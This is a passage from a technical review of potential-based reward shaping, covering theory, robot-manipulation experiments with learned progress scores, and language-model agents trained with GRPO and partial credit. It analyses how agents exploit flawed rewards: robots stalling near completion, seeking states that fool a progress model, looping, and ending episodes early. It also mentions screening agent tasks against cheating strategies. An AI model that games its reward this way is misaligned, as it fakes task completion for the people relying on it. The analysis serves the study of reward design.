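where n is the number of flags collected and t an estimate of the steps needed. With t = 40, it starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is on average halfway to its next target. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

Ng and colleagues reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time on grid tasks. These grids favoured shaping because they had no walls, so getting closer to the goal was always the right move. The designer could therefore write down nearly the whole value function in advance, which left the agent little to learn.

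### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the equivalence with initial Q-values described earlier, and his proof shows where any gain in speed has to come from. It uses Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values and, after each step, moves the entry for its last action by a fixed fraction of the error

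r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Take one learner that receives the shaping reward F, and another that doesn't but whose entries all start higher by Φ(s). Suppose that after some number of steps the two tables still differ by exactly Φ. If both learners then experience the same step, the error of the unshaped one is

r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Q is the shaped learner's table. The potentials can be moved out of the maximum, where they form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is F. The two errors are equal, both tables change by the same amount, and they still differ by Φ afterwards. By induction they always will.

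The two learners therefore behave alike under any exploration rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values within a state. One such rule is ε-greedy, which chooses the action with the highest Q-value except for a small share ε of moves, which it makes at random.

Shaping therefore helps such a learner only by changing which actions it tries before experience overwrites its initial value estimates. Wiewiora warns that in goal-directed tasks, an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal for the first time. In deterministic tasks, initial values that are too high keep this time polynomial, because an action's value falls when the agent tries it, which leads the agent to try the others.

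A progress score used as a starting guess for V* can be too low or too high. In the earlier 100-step example, the elapsed-time score never exceeds V*, so the guess is pessimistic throughout. In a 500-step task, V* is only 0.08 at the halfway point, so a score of 0.5 there is far too optimistic.

Theoretical results on learning speed cover only particular cases. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) proves that good shaping can reduce the experience an agent needs by letting it ignore large parts of the state space. The proof applies to an algorithm that uses the shaping term to adjust its exploration bonuses and limit its value estimates, not to an ordinary learner that just adds F to its reward. For ε-greedy learners, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a finding that efficiency depends on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potential.

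### Adding a constant to the potential

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this means for a designer. Suppose every Q-value starts at q. After the agent's first try of an action with shaped reward R′, that action's value rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)q

An ε-greedy agent tends to repeat actions whose value rose and avoid those whose value fell, so shaped rewards need to be above this threshold for good moves and below it for bad ones.

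Even the ideal potential V*, which gives the best actions a shaped reward of 0 and all others less, can fail to speed learning. When Müller and Kudenko used it on a 25 × 25 grid, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps if its Q-values started at 1 or −1. At 1, every action turns out worse than the agent estimated, so it has to try them all repeatedly. At −1, a poor action can turn out better than estimated, so the agent keeps choosing it. Starting at 0 worked, but the agent took much longer to settle because it could not tell the best action from one it had never tried. Starting slightly pessimistically, at 0.01 below zero, solved this.

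Changing the initial output of a neural network is awkward, so they change the potential instead. Adding a constant C to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the shaping reward by (1 − γ)C on every step except the last, and leaves all comparisons between those states intact. If r is the usual reward per step, the constant that removes the mismatch is

C = r/(1 − γ) − q

When r is zero, this is −q. It works because, by Wiewiora's result, raising every initial Q-value by 1 and lowering the potential by 1 cancel out, so the learner behaves as it would without either change.

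The test used a grid with γ = 0.95, initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, and a distance potential that points straight to the goal. With a reward only at the goal, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps for each initial Q-value.

With a reward of −1 per step, the matching constant again did best, but some runs converged quickly and others not at all. For q = 0 the constant is −20, the return of an agent that never finishes. The potential of a terminal state has to stay at zero, so the last step of every episode earns a large positive reward, even when the episode ends at a time limit. Some runs kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

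The potential also has to stay below 1 when q = 0 and the outcome reward is 1, or the step into the goal will look bad at first. If a designer doubled the peg's scores, inserting it from the mouth of the hole would earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Insertion would still be optimal, but the robot's first success would make it less likely to try again.

### Small improvements that look like losses

A continuous potential always gives some small changes the wrong sign. When potentials are positive, a step forward earns a negative shaping reward if it gains less than

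Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

For the peg at the mouth of the hole, this is the gain of about 0.009 from the first example. Lowering all potentials by 1 makes every forward step positive, but then slipping back by less than 0.001 also earns a positive reward. (Müller and Kudenko write that for positive potentials the problem is worst where the potential is low. Their own inequality implies the reverse.)

They reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, as 32 to the power of the original score. Once a constant has removed the mismatch with the initial values, the smallest gain that earns a positive reward is the same at every position. For γ = 0.99 it is about 0.003, which is smaller than the gain required with the original score near the hole, but larger near the start.

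Experiments on two standard control tasks tested the constant with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright on a cart, and the potential was highest when the pole was vertical. Zero and positive constants led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping. With negative constants, performance stayed close to zero. This is probably because a negative constant adds reward for ending the episode, which the agent can do by dropping the pole.

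In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, which is only a rough guide because the car has to slow down each time it turns. Only two of the tested constants, zero and −100, led to policies that solved the task reliably. The best policies came from −100, which is also the constant that the formula gives for q = 0. Here the ten runs per setting varied little, and the trouble with time limits did not recur.

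The results with other algorithms are less encouraging. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent learned to play a broker in a trading game that has an exact mathematical solution, so the true optimal value function could be used as the potential. The agent used PPO, which adjusts a neural-network policy directly. Over five paired runs, shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but an ideal potential might be expected to produce a clear one. *RECREG* (2026), on learning under safety rules, includes a grid world where automated potential-based shaping made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that a finite training run will reach the optimum.

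### A good potential and a poor one in the same maze

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared potentials of different quality and registered their main tests in advance. Their PPO agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line with a single opening. The line was either a wall or lava, and entering the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a small area around it. One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another measured the length of the shortest open path to the goal. The table gives the success rate averaged over training, with ten runs for each entry.

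| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. The straight-line potential did not help there, and it significantly slowed learning in the wall task with the smaller view. Agents without shaping already learned the wall task well, so shaping had little to improve. The path lengths came from a full map that the agent never saw, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of that information from that of shaping.

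Another 20 runs used a reward for any decrease in straight-line distance, with no penalty for increases, the same flaw as in the bicycle experiment. No agent learned either task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every episode.

Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but the potential was also 0 when an episode ended in lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Dying and succeeding earn the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, but an untrained agent responds to the 0.5 first. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. On a real robot, these early failures could be expensive even if the final policy were perfect.

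The low average of 0.65 in the last row comes from three of ten runs that never learned and looped until time ran out. A likely cause seemed to be that standing still earns a small positive reward when potentials are negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, which turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. They chose this test after seeing the earlier results and did not determine the cause. One possible cause is that PPO's value estimator has to learn V − Φ from a small local view, although Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid.

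*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which uses a learned image score as the potential in simulated robot tasks, states that the invariance guarantee does not apply when the score depends on a partial observation. That seems too strict. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, the shaping rewards cancel along every trajectory regardless of what the policy observes, so the ranking of policies does not change if the score for each visit to a state is the same when the agent enters and leaves. A partial observation can still make the shaped values harder to learn.

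### A running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with ten controlled joints to run at a commanded speed. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smooth motion and falls. Three shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 m and symmetrical legs. The robot received these terms either directly at every step, like a progress-level reward, or as the change in each term from one step to the next. The researchers trained each version ten times with PPO.

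The difference form learned only slightly faster than the others and reached a slightly higher basic reward. Its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. Direct shaping also kept the robot closer to the designer's guesses. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m with direct shaping and 0.639 m with the difference form, which suggests that the target of 0.60 m was not the best height for running.

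Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. Large weights made the robot sacrifice running for posture when the terms were added directly to the reward, but results were similar across the range when the terms were added as differences. Policy invariance would predict this similarity, but their shaping reward was not quite potential-based. Discounting it made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm, which means they tested the progress-difference reward.

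That reward decomposes into potential-based shaping plus a direct reward with 1% of the weight. The tuned weights were 1 for each difference term and between 1 and 5 for the direct terms. Even at ten times its tuned weight, a difference term therefore included a direct reward with a weight of only 0.1, no larger than the smallest direct weight in the sweep. The benchmark is good evidence that difference terms are easier to tune, but it can't show that dropping the discount is safe in general, because a running robot has no final step to delay.

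Without shaping, the robot often ran with its legs turned inwards and fell in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected this. If training had reliably found the best policy for the basic reward, adding a shaping term that barely changes which policy is best should have made little difference to the gait. Shaping may therefore have helped mainly by steering training away from a poor local solution.

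### Potentials from a vision-language model

In the experiments so far, the potential came from exact positions or joint angles. In June 2026, Müller and Kudenko published *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. In their method, a small vision-language model compares two camera images and picks the one closer to a goal described in a sentence. A second network learns a score from these choices, with 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko cap the score at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, in line with their earlier analysis of scale. When the score changes, the method recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps.

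The experiments compared the new potential with the outcome reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward. The tasks included pressing a button, opening a window and operating a simulated kitchen, with five runs per method. The new potential improved on the outcome reward on every task, and it also beat the hand-written reward on the button task. Adding the score directly did about as well on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks.

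The gains are surprising given how poor the labels were. The model chose the right image in 75% of comparisons for the microwave but only 59% for the button and 55% for the window, where always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. On drawer and door tasks it did slightly worse than that, yet shaping seemed to help a little.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model on the door task with a program that gave correct labels except for a fixed share of wrong ones. They did 20 runs at each error rate. Agents generally learned faster when the labels were more accurate. Labels that were mostly wrong tended to slow early learning, but even when every label was wrong, the agents eventually learned the task and did better than agents without shaping.

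This last result supports the theorem that a bad potential cannot change the goal, but it also casts doubt on the size of the benefit. A potential that ranks every pair backwards gives no useful guidance, so something else must have helped. Müller and Kudenko suggest that it caused more exploration. The gain may also come from a difference in how much experience the methods stored, which was 200,000 steps with shaping and 1,000,000 without. A control with equal storage would show how much of the gain comes from the potential.

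The wrong answers in this test were also spread at random over the image pairs, except at the extremes, so many average out when a network learns from thousands of comparisons. By contrast, a progress model that scores a resting peg as inserted makes the same error every time, and an agent can learn to seek out the position that causes it. In all of the robot-arm tasks here, the simulator determined when the object had reached its goal. The experiments can therefore measure how potentials affect learning speed and how sensitive learning is to their scale, but they don't show what an agent does when it can exploit errors in both the progress score and the test of success.

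## Experiments with learned progress models in robot manipulation

On a real robot, no simulator reports the peg's position, so a progress model has to compute the potential from camera images. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan and colleagues also use this model to decide when the task is complete. Their experiments include the most direct evidence that real robots stall without policy-invariant shaping, but this evidence comes from a single comparison with few published details.

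### From camera images to a score

Tan and colleagues trained a vision-language model on 35 million examples from about 3,400 hours of video, most of it showing robots and about a quarter showing people. Each example contains a task description, images of the start and finished states, and views from several cameras at an earlier and a later moment. The model outputs the relative progress between the two moments, called the hop, as a percentage. Several cameras help because the gripper often hides the object from one of them.

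Random pairs of moments from these recordings mostly show small steps forward, so a model trained on them would get few examples of mistakes. Tan and colleagues balanced the examples so that large losses of progress appear as often as small gains. In about 5% of the examples, the two moments are almost simultaneous and the label is zero, which makes the model less likely to predict progress when the robot stands still.

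For a new task, they fine-tune the model on one demonstration. While the robot trains, the system averages the three estimates described earlier. Suppose the last score was 0.6 and the peg has just reached the hole. A hop of 0.7 from the previous step gives 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. A hop of 0.93 from the start gives 0.93, and a hop of −0.11 from the goal gives 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. The average is 0.90.

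The model's ordering of shuffled video frames had an average correlation of about 0.95 with their true order, but a score that simply rose with time would also do well on this test. A more relevant test used 180 robot attempts, split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. The model classified 92.8% of them correctly with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also reached 83.9%, and general-purpose models like it often mistook near misses for successes.

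### One model for the potential and for success

The robot's reward at each step is

r_gold + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where r_gold is 1 if the new score is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Using the score to decide success changes what the theorem guarantees. Shaping preserves the best policy for reaching a score of 0.95, which is the best policy for inserting the peg only if the score is right.

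Suppose the model gives a peg resting at the hole a score of 0.96. With γ = 0.98, the value Tan and colleagues used on real robots, resting the peg there after 30 steps earns a discounted outcome reward of 0.55, while inserting it after 35 steps earns 0.49. The best policy is therefore to stop at the hole, even though the shaping reward has the right form.

The 92.8% accuracy comes from a test that counted an attempt as successful if its final score exceeded 0.8 and its average over the last third exceeded 0.6. A single step at 0.95 is enough to trigger the reward, so a brief error can do it, and the accuracy figure does not measure how often this happens.

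Tan and colleagues offer an optional check against falsely high scores in unfamiliar situations. It compares the estimate from the start, F, with the estimate from the goal, B, because these tend to diverge in situations unlike the training data. With m as their mean, each update to the score has a weight of

w = exp(−α(|B − F|/m)²)

If the estimates agree, w is close to 1 and the score moves to the average of m and the step-by-step estimate. If they disagree, w is close to 0 and the score stays where it was.

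Dividing by m makes the check strictest at the start of a task, where Tan and colleagues consider precise guidance most important. With α = 20, the value they list for simulation, estimates of 0.05 and 0.10 give a weight of 0.0001, so the score hardly moves. Estimates of 0.82 and 0.98 are further apart but still give a weight of about 0.5. The check is most lenient near completion, where a false score can earn the outcome reward. It also misses errors that both estimates share, such as mistaking a resting peg for an inserted one. If a peg slips in an unfamiliar way, the check may keep the old, high score.

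### Faster learning in simulation, higher success on robots

The main experiments compared this reward with an outcome reward alone and with imitation of 50 demonstrations. The table lists the number of episodes each method took to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Method | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Episodes | Success, 8 real tasks | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
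| Outcome reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| *Robo-Dopamine* | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

In simulation, both rewards led to nearly the same success rate, as expected from policy invariance when training runs long enough. Shaping reached that rate with 29% fewer episodes.

On the real robots, the final success rate is 27 percentage points higher with *Robo-Dopamine* than with the outcome reward. If both methods used the same correct test of success, they would have the same best policy under the theorem, and the gap would reflect how much each had learned by the end of training. The episode counts understate this difference because they measure how long each method takes to reach 80% of its own final rate, which is a success rate of 76% for *Robo-Dopamine* but only 54% for the outcome reward.

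The tasks included fitting a block onto four pegs, capping a pen and zipping a bag. The robots had help beyond the reward, since training started from demonstrations, a person corrected unsafe actions, and the learning objective kept a term for imitating demonstrations. This help makes a robot more likely to see at least one success, so it may also reduce the risk of stalling.

### What the stagnation experiment changed

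Tan and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed on three of the real tasks. The full system succeeded in 85.0% of trials. Without policy-invariant shaping, success fell to 41.3%, the largest drop of any change they tested. They report that the robots reached "good-enough" states and stopped there, and they take this as confirmation of the semantic trap.

The paper does not define the reward that replaced the shaping or say whether r_gold was kept. Its appendix on experimental details describes the learning algorithm and all eight tasks but not this comparison. The paper's wording is consistent with at least three replacements, which have very different effects in the peg example. The table uses γ = 0.98 and assumes, as before, that the robot needs 20 steps to recover from a failed insertion.

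| Possible replacement | Success chance needed for trying to beat holding still |
|---|---|
| Progress-difference reward with outcome reward | 0.21 |
| Progress-difference reward alone | 0.75 |
| Progress-level reward with outcome reward | No chance is high enough |

If Tan and colleagues kept the outcome reward and removed only the discount from the shaping term, the risk of failed attempts probably doesn't explain the result by itself. The full system succeeded 85.0% of the time, so the robots could learn to succeed far more often than one time in five. Even if a failed attempt lost all progress for good, trying would be better than stalling if the chance of success were above 0.45. Stalling could still be optimal when corrections are long, since withdrawing a jammed peg would yield a lower return than stalling if the robot needed more than 65 steps to insert it. Otherwise, the robots probably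 stopped because early failures taught them to avoid the last step before they had learned to do it.

If Tan and colleagues also removed the outcome reward, the stalling is easier to explain. But the experiment would then have changed two things at once, so it couldn't show that the discount factor caused the 43.7-point drop.

The number of trials is also unknown. It wasn't a single set of 20 per task, as in the paper's generalisation test, because that would make 60 trials in total, and no whole number of successes out of 60 gives 41.3%. Chance in the final evaluation is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but real-robot training can vary from run to run, and Tan and colleagues don't report how many runs they did. A cleaner test would keep the score and the outcome reward the same, change only the factor in front of Φ(next state), and record how long each robot waits near completion.

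Success also fell to between 62.5% and 70.0% with only one of the three progress estimates, and to 63.2% without fine-tuning on a demonstration. These results mix slower learning with a different goal, because a worse score also changes which states earn the outcome reward. If a separate sensor tested for success, a worse potential could only slow learning.

### Teaching the score to fall

A progress model trained on elapsed time may keep raising its score when a robot drops a cup. *Event2Reward* addresses this with labels for events within an attempt. The labels only need to rank a dropped cup below a cup in the gripper, without giving the dropped cup a specific progress value.

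The labels cover stalls, losses followed by recovery, losses without recovery, and attempts that stop advancing. Each label adds a penalty to the model's training. During a stall, the score may move by up to 0.02 from its earlier value without penalty. After an unrecovered loss, the score must be at least 0.1 lower than before. If the robot recovers, the score during the loss must be lower than it was before the loss and after the recovery. Ordinary successful recordings still have elapsed-time labels, which set the overall scale.

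The researchers started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, nearly two thirds of which were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the recordings independently. On one subset of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time, and third-party reviewers examined the disagreements.

An experiment on four long simulated tasks varied only how the progress model was trained. The robot started with a fixed policy and learned small corrections to it, with five runs per task. The table gives the average success rate at the last evaluation.

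| Training of the progress model | Success |
|---|---|
| No progress model, outcome reward only | 27.1% |
| Elapsed time | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and rankings of whole attempts | 46.9% |
| Event labels only | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time and event labels | 74.7% |

The model trained only on event labels gave nearly every state a score between 0.001 and 0.005, so its shaping reward was close to zero and the robot was in effect learning from the outcome reward alone. The 9-point gap between this condition and the one that used only the outcome reward gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The 29-point gain from adding event labels to elapsed time is much larger.

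Training on rankings did not help, although the resulting model picked the successful attempt in 96% of pairs. A ranking shows which attempt was better, but not which step went wrong. Even the best model often missed losses of progress. After an unrecovered loss, it gave a lower score than before the loss in only 54% of comparisons, compared with 42% for the model trained on elapsed time alone.

A broader test covered 40 tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. It included the model from *Robo-Dopamine*, as well as Robometer, another general-purpose reward model. Each of the three models tested supplied the potential for the same discounted shaping formula.

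| Source of the potential | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, outcome reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| *Robo-Dopamine* | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| *Event2Reward* | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

The *Robo-Dopamine* model did no better than the outcome reward on two of the four groups. The test did not fully replicate its method, because it used only the model's estimate from the start instead of the average of three estimates. It also adapted the model with one demonstration per task, while the other two models learned from about 20 recordings per task. Robometer learned from the same recordings as *Event2Reward* but did 10 points worse than no shaping on the goal tasks. Evidently, a safe shaping formula doesn't make a poor score useful within a limited training budget.

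Real robots trained for 30 minutes on six tasks, with three runs per task and 20 trials after each run. On three insertion tasks, *Event2Reward* reached an average success rate of 60.0%, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for the outcome reward. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%.

These experiments test the quality of the progress score rather than the effect of the discount. None of them used undiscounted differences, and with γ = 0.998, the usual value in simulation, discounting changes the reward for holding a peg at a score of 0.9 by only 0.0018 per step. The better scores could also have helped a robot trained with undiscounted differences.

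### Credit for near misses

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise an objection like that of Cipollone and colleagues: a robot that drops an object at the last moment receives nearly the same total shaping reward as one that never picked it up. They call this potential collapse and argue that it makes training unstable.

Their method, FLORA, computes progress with a short program that a language model writes from five demonstrations. The program reads the tracked positions of points on the gripper, the object and the target, and a numerical search tunes its thresholds. FLORA then divides the range of scores into equal levels, called milestones, and remembers the highest milestone m that the robot has reached. Each milestone has a bonus, and Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses up to m. The reward is

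R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

If the robot drops the object, Φ falls but m does not.

The paper proves that every optimal policy under this reward is also optimal for the original task. The proof treats the state and the milestone m as one larger state, which makes Φ + Ψ an ordinary potential, so the 1999 theorem applies. The outcome reward and the robot's movements do not depend on m, so remembering m cannot change the best return available from any physical state. FLORA is therefore a case of the history-based potentials described earlier.

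The theorem, however, limits what milestones can do about near misses. In an endless episode, the milestone rewards cancel like any other potential, because a penalty of (1 − γ)Ψ(m) per step offsets the robot's bonuses. Suppose there are ten milestones worth 0.1 each, γ is 0.99, and a robot reaches a progress of 0.9 before dropping the peg. If the episode stops after 50 steps and Ψ keeps its value, the near miss adds 0.54 to the total return, the same amount as holding the peg at the hole did under ordinary shaping. Setting the last potential to zero removes this remainder. Milestones can therefore give a near miss a different total return from no attempt only if they leave a remainder at the end.

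This remainder is less harmful than the one from the ordinary score. A failed insertion doesn't lower the highest milestone, so the robot has no reason to wait at the hole to protect it. Milestones can also help an algorithm that learns step by step, because the robot receives the bonus when it makes progress and doesn't immediately lose it if the score later drops.

Xu and colleagues compared the milestone reward with ordinary potential-based shaping and with the progress-level reward on two simulated tasks, pulling a lever and inserting a peg from the side. Training with ordinary shaping was unstable, while training with the milestone reward was faster and converged reliably. The results suggest that milestones help learning, at least on these tasks, but the comparison did not include undiscounted differences.

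An experiment on a real robot arm compared FLORA with an outcome reward and with a version of the *ReWiND* progress model. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials after each period of training.

| Task | Training time | Outcome reward | *ReWiND* | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Opening a box | 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
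| Inserting a peg | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

FLORA's clear advantage may come more from the score than from the milestones, because a score based on tracked points depends less on the appearance of the scene. When Xu and colleagues moved the box, turned the camera or used a different box, the same program still led to between 15 and 20 successes after 30 minutes, compared with between 0 and 10 for the *ReWiND* version.

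They acknowledge that the milestones offer no compensation for the penalty on withdrawing a jammed peg, and conclude that the reward discourages the best recovery. By their own theorem, however, withdrawing remains optimal. (They describe the milestone reward during withdrawal as zero. Their formula gives a small penalty of (1 − γ)Ψ(m).)

### Undiscounted differences on recorded data

*Grana* comes closest to testing the risky formula because it trains robots on undiscounted progress differences. It identifies the current subtask from a list, then estimates progress within it. If the robot has completed six of nine subtasks and is halfway through the seventh, its score is 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it was inserting, the score falls only to 6/9 because the robot keeps credit for completed subtasks.

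The policy chooses actions in chunks of 20 steps. The reward for a chunk is

Σ γʲ [P(s_{t+j+1}) − P(s_{t+j})]

where P is the predicted progress, γ is 0.997 and j runs from 0 to 19. This looks similar to potential-based shaping, but the discount is outside the brackets. It shrinks later differences without correcting the difference itself. The formula also has no separate outcome reward.

The policy learned offline, without collecting new experience, from 50 recorded attempts at inserting a star-shaped object and 45 at moving a tube from a box to a rack. It succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on the first task and 8 of 12 on the second. A policy trained with the best rival progress model and the same reward formula succeeded in 10 of 20 and 5 of 12. Three extra successes on each task are weak evidence that the rival model is worse, and the comparison does not test the formula because every model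 used the same one.

*Grana* neither reports nor measures stalling in these policies, so the 11 failed trials could include robots that stopped just short of completion. The discount factor alone doesn't rule out stalling. In the peg example with γ = 0.997, no outcome reward and a 20-step recovery, trying is better than holding still if the chance of success exceeds 0.34. But 20 steps take less than a second at 30 actions a second, the rate in *Grana*'s imitation experiments. A ten-second recovery would take 300 steps and raise the threshold to 0.84.

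Offline training is a more likely protection. The learning method estimates the value of recorded actions and keeps its policy updates close to the recorded behaviour, which came from a policy trained to imitate people doing the task. If the recordings contain few long waits, the robot can't easily discover that waiting forever earns more. An online learner could try waiting, find that it avoids losses, and do it more often. The protection is partial because offline learning can still favour a recorded pause over a risky attempt.

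Correcting the discount might not be enough to restore policy invariance here. *Grana* scores each moment from images taken around it, including some from later in the recording, so the score can depend on the action the robot is about to take. As with potentials that depend on actions, subtracting such a score could change which action looks best.

### Using progress without maximising it

A designer can also use progress to choose which recorded actions a robot should imitate. The robot then doesn't maximise a sum of progress rewards, so it gains nothing by holding a high score for a long time. *ARS*, from September 2026, uses progress in this way, and *Grana* tests the approach on assembling a model aeroplane and a model car, tasks that each take three to five minutes.

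*Grana* gives each recorded action a weight of 1 if progress rises quickly, 0.5 if it changes little and 0 if it falls clearly. Training then copies actions in proportion to their weights. The first round used 20 demonstrations and 12 recordings collected with the initial policy. Weighted imitation succeeded in 7 of 12 trials on each task, compared with 5 of 12 for ordinary imitation.

The second round combined the 20 demonstrations with 12 new successful attempts by the best policy so far. Because all 12 succeeded, it was impossible to tell from their outcomes which actions were useful. Weighted imitation succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on the aeroplane and 8 of 12 on the car, compared with 6 and 5 for ordinary imitation. Over both rounds, weighted imitation succeeded in 31 of 48 trials and ordinary imitation in 21 of 48.

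The method still gives a weight of 0.5 to actions that leave progress unchanged, so the robot learns to copy some waiting. The robot may also fail to learn necessary corrections. For example, withdrawing a jammed peg lowers the progress score, so it can get a weight of 0 even when it makes the later insertion possible.

*Grana* also uses progress scores while a trained robot is working. If the score has not risen for some time, or the robot skips ahead to a later subtask, the system pauses and generates four possible continuations as short predicted videos. It scores the last frame of each and carries out the actions with the highest predicted progress. In toy tractor assembly, this raised the number of completed attempts from 2 to 9 out of 10 without further training. In the remaining attempt, the robot mounted all four wheels but never set the tractor upright.

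## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task by writing commands or choosing actions in text and reading the results, often over dozens of turns. Early in training it rarely finishes a long task, so researchers have tried rewarding it for partial progress. These agents often learn by a method that compares whole attempts, and fully policy-invariant shaping has no effect under that method.

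### Comparing attempts at the same task

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task G times from the same starting state. If attempt i earns a total reward of R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

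The total is a plain sum, which corresponds to γ = 1. The progress-difference reward and the potential-based reward then have the same formula, and holding still no longer earns the small reward that discounting created. The choice of final potential still matters. If the designer sets it to zero, shaping adds −Φ(s_0) to every attempt's total. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so the group mean shifts by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels the shift.

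Suppose four attempts start from a score of 0.2, reach 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and all fail. Each attempt's total reward is 0 with the outcome reward alone and −0.2 with policy-invariant shaping. Because the totals are equal in both cases, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempt that nearly succeeded. Cipollone and colleagues pointed out this drawback of a terminal potential of zero.

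Groups like this are common on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. In *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, Zhou and Li (2026) found that early in training on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, over 90% of steps had an advantage of zero under GRPO.

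### Keeping the last potential on purpose

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, give up policy invariance to get a signal from failed groups. They keep the potential of the final state, with a weight λ of 0.25. The untouched task has a score of 0, so the total reward is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + λΦ(s_T)

The score comes from the true state of the task rather than from a learned progress model. For each task, a program first generates a complete and correct data set, such as a retailer's customers and sales. It saves the data as files, then damages them, for example by duplicating some records and removing others, and logs the damage. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files. Because the program keeps the correct version, it can grade the agent's files after every turn.

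The score is a weighted sum over checkpoints, such as the table layout, the sales table and the summary figures. Each checkpoint counts for no more than the weakest checkpoint it depends on. If the sales table is 60% correct, summaries built on it count as 60% at most, even if they look perfect. The score falls if the agent overwrites a correct table with a bad one, and it reaches 1 exactly when a separate pass/fail test would accept the files. Hu and colleagues add a task to the training set only if 14 cheating strategies, such as copying the input, all score 0.

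A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no failure can outscore a success. In the example with four failed attempts, the totals would now differ, and the attempt that reached 0.9 would have the highest advantage.

### When partial credit outweighs success

The ranking of single attempts does not carry over to policies that pass only some of the time. Suppose policy A passes 10% of the time and its failures end at a score of 0.9, while policy B passes 20% of the time and its failures end at 0.1. Their expected rewards are

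A: 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.328

B: 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.270

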